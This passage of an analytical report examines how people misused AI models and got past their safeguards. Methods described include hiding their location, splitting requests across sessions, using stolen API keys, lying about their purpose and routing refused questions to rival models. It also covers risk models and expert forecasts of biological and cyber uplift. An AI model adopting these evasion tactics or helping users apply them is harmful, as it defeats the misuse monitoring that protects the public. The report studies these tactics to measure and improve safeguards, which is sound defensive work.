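| A bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve | Evaded the regional restriction, but classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Scientific training and probably virus samples |
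| A Russian procurement manager buying goods for defence customers | Hid their location; each request looked like ordinary office work | Existing import routes, and the option of doing the paperwork by hand |

Anthropic included the scientists because the same research could help make either a vaccine or a weapon. It does not claim that they intended harm.

The users in these cases lied about their purpose, divided their work or hid their identities and locations. None of the five accounts mentions look-alike letters or prompts filled with hundreds of examples. Simple deception may have been enough against the models these people used. Disguised text may also have worked so well elsewhere that Anthropic never noticed it, or the company may have left such details out.

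A stolen key isn't a jailbreak, because the model still has its refusal training and classifiers. But the developer's monitoring attributes the activity to an innocent customer, and the attacker loses only one key if it is banned. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets this way. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators based that judgement on professional experience, but they had no similar activist working without a model to compare.

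The Yemeni case is the clearest example of request splitting over separate sessions. The engineers used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software. They test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Claude probably saved them a good deal of programming time but couldn't have supplied the hardware. A partial block may have slowed the work without stopping it.

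In biology, some of the most worrying requests needed no jailbreak. Another reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The safeguards also did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the relevant classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds. The company concludes that no classifier can judge a specialist's intent from the text alone, and that developers should reserve the most advanced biological abilities for vetted users.

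Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher gained little, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the best evidence in the report that classifiers help, because they appear to have pushed a determined user to much less useful models. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and it reflects well on the company's safeguards.

Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Attackers who could achieve their goals with an older, less guarded model also had little reason to try Fable or Mythos.

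### Attacks with open models and resold access

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their systems, said on November 24, 2026 that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that lets a model carry out an attack step by step. Developers had originally built it for authorised security testing. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the availability of this software, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

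An attacker with an open model can remove its refusal training. Someone who buys resold access still faces the model's safeguards, but deals with the reseller instead of the developer. The rise is poor evidence of how well the safeguards on leading commercial models resist jailbreaks, because many of these attackers may never have needed to jailbreak a model.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and it judged that their software gave them no capability they couldn't already get, but it still described the result as an uplift in capability. Both statements can be true if the gain is in speed and cost. Suppose an attacker can break into 2% of the organisations they try. Working by hand, they try 100 in a month and get into two. With automated software, they try 5,000 in a month and get into 100, which is 50 times as many victims at the same success rate.

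Some of Anthropic's cases involved previously unknown flaws. The activist exploited one, and a group of Chinese-speaking operators used Claude in a search that produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This is compatible with the NCSC's account, because the NCSC was describing the incidents that organisations commonly report, while Anthropic selected unusual ones. Both organisations agree that most attacks still depend on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

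The statement, as Martin reports it, gives no number of attacks, and its timing is a little puzzling. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Exploitation may have risen more slowly than the discovery of flaws, or reports may have taken time to reach the agency. Organisations that had heard the warnings may also have become quicker to attribute attacks to AI.

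The FBI has since described the same trend. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, reports largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super Intelligence" here means ordinary AI; *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order requires the term. The FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, so its notice supports the claim that such attacks are happening but can't show how much AI contributed to them.

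An attacker who lost access to a commercial model would often have a reasonable substitute in open-weight models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes these models as extremely useful for coordinating hacking tasks. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A jailbreak of a leading model may therefore add little to routine attacks, but it would add more for an attacker who needs to find new flaws.

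### Two bombings

Investigators sometimes recover a suspect's chatbot conversations, which can show what the person asked. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activity. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors later alleged that he had used an AI chat application to research explosives.

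The public accounts mention no jailbreak in either case. The bombers seem to have asked questions the chatbots were willing to answer. Both men also had other help. The soldier had military training, and prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals to the Palm Springs bomber. The bombers might well have found the same information with a search engine. But help with public information can still be uplift, so OpenAI's reply doesn't establish that ChatGPT made no difference. Both bombers and the accused accomplice died, and no trial tested the evidence.

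### Who is missing from the reports

A developer can examine only the traffic on its own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's data would then understate what the most capable attackers do.

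Skilled attackers are also harder to catch on the models that a developer monitors. Suppose 100 clumsy attackers and 20 skilled ones use a model, and the developer catches 80% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the skilled ones. It will report 80 clumsy attackers and four skilled ones, so skilled attackers will make up about 5% of the reported cases but 17% of the real ones. The most successful jailbreaks are likely to be missing for the same reason, and a list of techniques taken from reported cases will favour those that soon get the attacker caught.

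*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, the help the model could give and the possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. This rise may reflect changes in detection rather than in crime.

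Better detection could produce the same rise with no change in the attackers. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 (33.5 / 66.5) in the first half to about 1.28 (56.1 / 43.9) in the second. The same increase would appear if Anthropic became roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also found a modest shift in users' requests, away from writing malicious software and toward exploring networks they had already entered, which suggests that some of the rise is real. However, they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample can't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

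The espionage campaign was unusual compared with the misuse in the same data. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. Most of these people used Claude to help them prepare, and few handed a whole attack over to it.

### What offenders do after a block

None of these reports has a control group like those in the trials with volunteers. In its threat report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Investigators can observe the harm caused with AI, but they have to estimate what the actor would have done without it by drawing on experience of earlier attackers, who had different targets, tools and skills.

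How an offender responds to a refusal or a ban gives some indication of how much they valued the model. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' reseller in May 2026, and the operator was back within days, which suggests that the customers valued Claude. The reseller also built and tested a system for sending sensitive biology questions to other models, so Claude's refusals didn't leave the customers without help. It is unknown whether the other models' answers were as good. If they were much worse, the classifier reduced the uplift even though the research went on.

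Anthropic can't tell from its own records how much help the block withheld, because the refused questions went to its competitors. It shared its findings with the other affected developers, who may have the answers those questions received. Specialists could estimate the help withheld, at least roughly, by grading those answers against what Claude would have written without safeguards.

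## From the difficulty of a jailbreak to the added risk: models and expert forecasts

Analysts estimate how much risk a weak safeguard adds by combining test results, such as the hours a jailbreak takes, with assumptions about how many people would attempt something harmful, how long they would keep trying and how much the model would help them.

### A safety case for safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through this whole calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated level. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model could seriously help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

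The developer first measures how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers a whole project, and hired testers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer receives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer), and each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Because bans would interrupt the test, testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their record whenever they would have lost an account. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

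The annual risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without its model and again for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

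Safeguards affect only p(t). If an attacker needs extra time E to obtain the answers that an unguarded model would have given by time t, then

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

The attacker eventually gets the same help, but some attackers will have given up by then.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Each year 1,000 people begin a harmful project, and anyone who puts in the required time succeeds. The project takes 50 weeks without the model, 20 weeks with an unguarded version, and 40 weeks with the guarded version, because getting past the safeguards adds 20 weeks. People give up at a steady rate, after ten weeks on average, so the share who last t weeks is e^(−t/10).

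About 7 succeed without the model (1,000 × e^(−5)), 18 with the guarded model, and 135 with the unguarded one. The model adds about 12 successes a year with its safeguards and 129 without them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Successes without the model | Successes with the guarded model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Twice as many people try | 13 | 37 | 23 |
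| Getting past the safeguards takes 10 weeks instead of 20 | 7 | 50 | 43 |
| People last 20 weeks on average instead of 10 | 82 | 135 | 53 |
| A public jailbreak works for four weeks | 7 | 27 | 21 |
| A public jailbreak works indefinitely | 7 | 135 | 129 |

The two jailbreak rows assume that everyone starts on the day the jailbreak appears. The jailbreak lets them do eight weeks of work in four, so if the developer fixes it after four weeks, they save at most four weeks.

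A jailbreak that nobody fixes changes the result most, because it removes all the extra effort that the safeguards require of attackers. Among the inputs varied by a factor of two, the attackers' patience matters most, and it is the one that a developer can't measure by testing its product. The shape of the patience curve matters too. If all 1,000 people were prepared to spend a full year, they would all succeed even without the model, so the safeguards wouldn't stop any of them.

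In the same example, suppose a universal jailbreak takes expert testers seven hours to find and then keeps working. Finding it would add about one working day to a 20-week project and reduce the number of successes only from 135 to 133. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break can reduce successes much more than this if novices need far longer, or if bans and fixes force the attacker to restart the search many times.

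### How quickly a developer has to react

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak to test how long a developer could take to respond. The jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless while some novices were partway through their projects. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because even an attacker with full access still had months of work to do. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore have responded in time.

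This result relies on the assumption that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak is widely publicized. The argument also fails for harm that takes only days or needs only a few answers, as some cyberattacks do. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and the uncertainty of their inputs, and call their calculation a "toy model". The UK AI Security Institute, several of whose staff worked on the paper, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one of several ways to connect tests with decisions.

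### What experts forecast about biological risk

Risk models need numerical estimates, which experts and forecasters can supply. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that likelihood. Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the study in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

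| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

These figures come from the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The superforecasters gave similar answers on AI capabilities. Oddly, the experts raised their estimate slightly more for a test score than for half of all non-experts making a live virus, which sounds far more alarming. The difference is small, but it suggests that the experts weren't weighing the conditions on one consistent scale.

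The last row combines three safeguards. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, the most capable models would all have closed weights, and the law in major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed nearly nine tenths of the increase. Because the 0.4% figure reflects all three, it can't show what better protection against jailbreaks would achieve by itself.

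### How far those conditions have been met

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. No published trial has come close to meeting the condition about non-experts. In Active Site's laboratory trial, only about 5% of the novices with access to models finished the core tasks. The package of safeguards is also incomplete, since developers still release capable open-weight models.

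Taken literally, the survey implied that the annual risk had risen to about 1.5% once o3 passed the test. Some months after o3's result, while the Active Site trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the groups differed and the second survey's definition was slightly broader. But it suggests either that the first group had read too much into a test score or that the second group gave the score little weight.

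When respondents learned that models had helped novices less than expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future laboratory trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold difference raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles.

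Righetti (2025) examined those obstacles in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups by multiplying six factors: how many people have the relevant background, what share could do the laboratory work, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would try, how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than trained biologists.

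Righetti also assumed that more people would try if they knew AI could help them, an effect that Clymer and colleagues left out of their simulation. Because the factors multiply, a rise in both ability and willingness does much more damage than a rise in either alone. The estimates are for AI without safeguards and are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure.

### Comparable work on cyber risk

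*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of different cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In seven of the nine, AI systems from late 2025 increased the expected damage. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so they don't account for the difficulty of jailbreaking. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models simulating experts supplied the other estimates. Where the two could be compared, the human experts predicted much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

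GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, was closer in design to the biological survey. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. John Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts how likely at least one worm was to cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when the experts assumed that a specified AI capability was widely available. The experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

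The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts about cybercrime that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, or $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The rapid-progress forecast is 52% higher than the slow-progress one, but the difference comes from all uses of AI in crime, including deepfakes and personalised fraud that may need no jailbreak.

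An extreme attack may depend less on any single answer from a model. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage and finds no single technical step that holds attackers back. Attackers appear to lack the capacity to run such a large operation. A jailbreak that produces one piece of code would do little to provide that capacity, but one that let AI agents run much of the operation might help.

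### Few data and divided experts

One objection to all these estimates is that attackers don't report their attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that many organisations don't disclose breaches and that attackers keep adapting, so a model built on past incidents soon becomes outdated. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that estimates of what cybercrime costs today vary widely, so even the starting point is uncertain.

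The modellers reply that developers and governments must decide anyway, and an explicit estimate is better than a hidden one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fills the gaps by questioning experts in structured rounds. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing pessimistic values, though they warn that too much pessimism leads to false alarms.

Some results also hold despite the lack of data. In the worked example, the safeguards remove about 91% of the risk that the unguarded model would add. That share would be the same with ten attempts a year as with 1,000, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how many attempts to expect. But it needs to estimate that number to show that the risk is below a fixed limit, which is the purpose of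 a safety case.

Experts also disagree too much for a median to be very informative. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the five-year chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical safeguards. By comparison, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to only about 1.5% over five years. Part of the gap arises because the larger study included cyberattacks and counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic.

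Knowledge of the subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Virologists predicted that 30% of the Active Site trial's control group would finish the core tasks, and that 40% of the group with models would. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results, both below 7%. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much a model helps with one specific step of a cyberattack.

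Murray and colleagues answer that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their study, the experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This indicates where better evidence would help most. Forecasts can also converge. After Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the trial's results, their estimates covered a much narrower range. They had also seen one another's forecasts, though, so some may have moved toward the group.

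### When the attacker can choose the model

A sound safety case for one model can still be a poor guide to the risk to the public, because an attacker can use a different model. Suppose the people in the worked example can also download a weaker open-weight model with no working safeguards, and the project takes 35 weeks with it. They will choose it over the guarded model, with which the project takes 40 weeks. About 30 of the 1,000 now succeed, compared with 7 if no AI were available. The guarded model adds no successes, so doubling the strength of its safeguards would not prevent any.

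Those safeguards still matter, because if they failed completely, the project would take 20 weeks and 135 people would succeed instead of 30. The benefit of guarding the best model therefore depends on how much more capable it is than the best unguarded one.

The best closed models are not far ahead of open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that the gap is six months to a year. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model.

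Besides removing the safeguards, an attacker using one of the largest open models needs expensive hardware and the technical skill to run and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but raises concern about highly motivated users. A novice may also need less skill if someone else has already modified a model and shared it. In the example, the need for hardware and skill would add weeks to the 35, and if the total rose above 40, the guarded model would again be the attacker's better choice.

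Risk models differ in how they treat help from rival AI models. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the developer's model to one without it. That is the right comparison for the developer's decision, but it counts help from rival models as part of the baseline. Righetti estimates the effect of AI reaching a given level of ability, whichever company's model reaches it first. This estimate is closer to the risk the public faces, but a developer can't use it to work out how much of that risk comes from a jailbreak of its own model.
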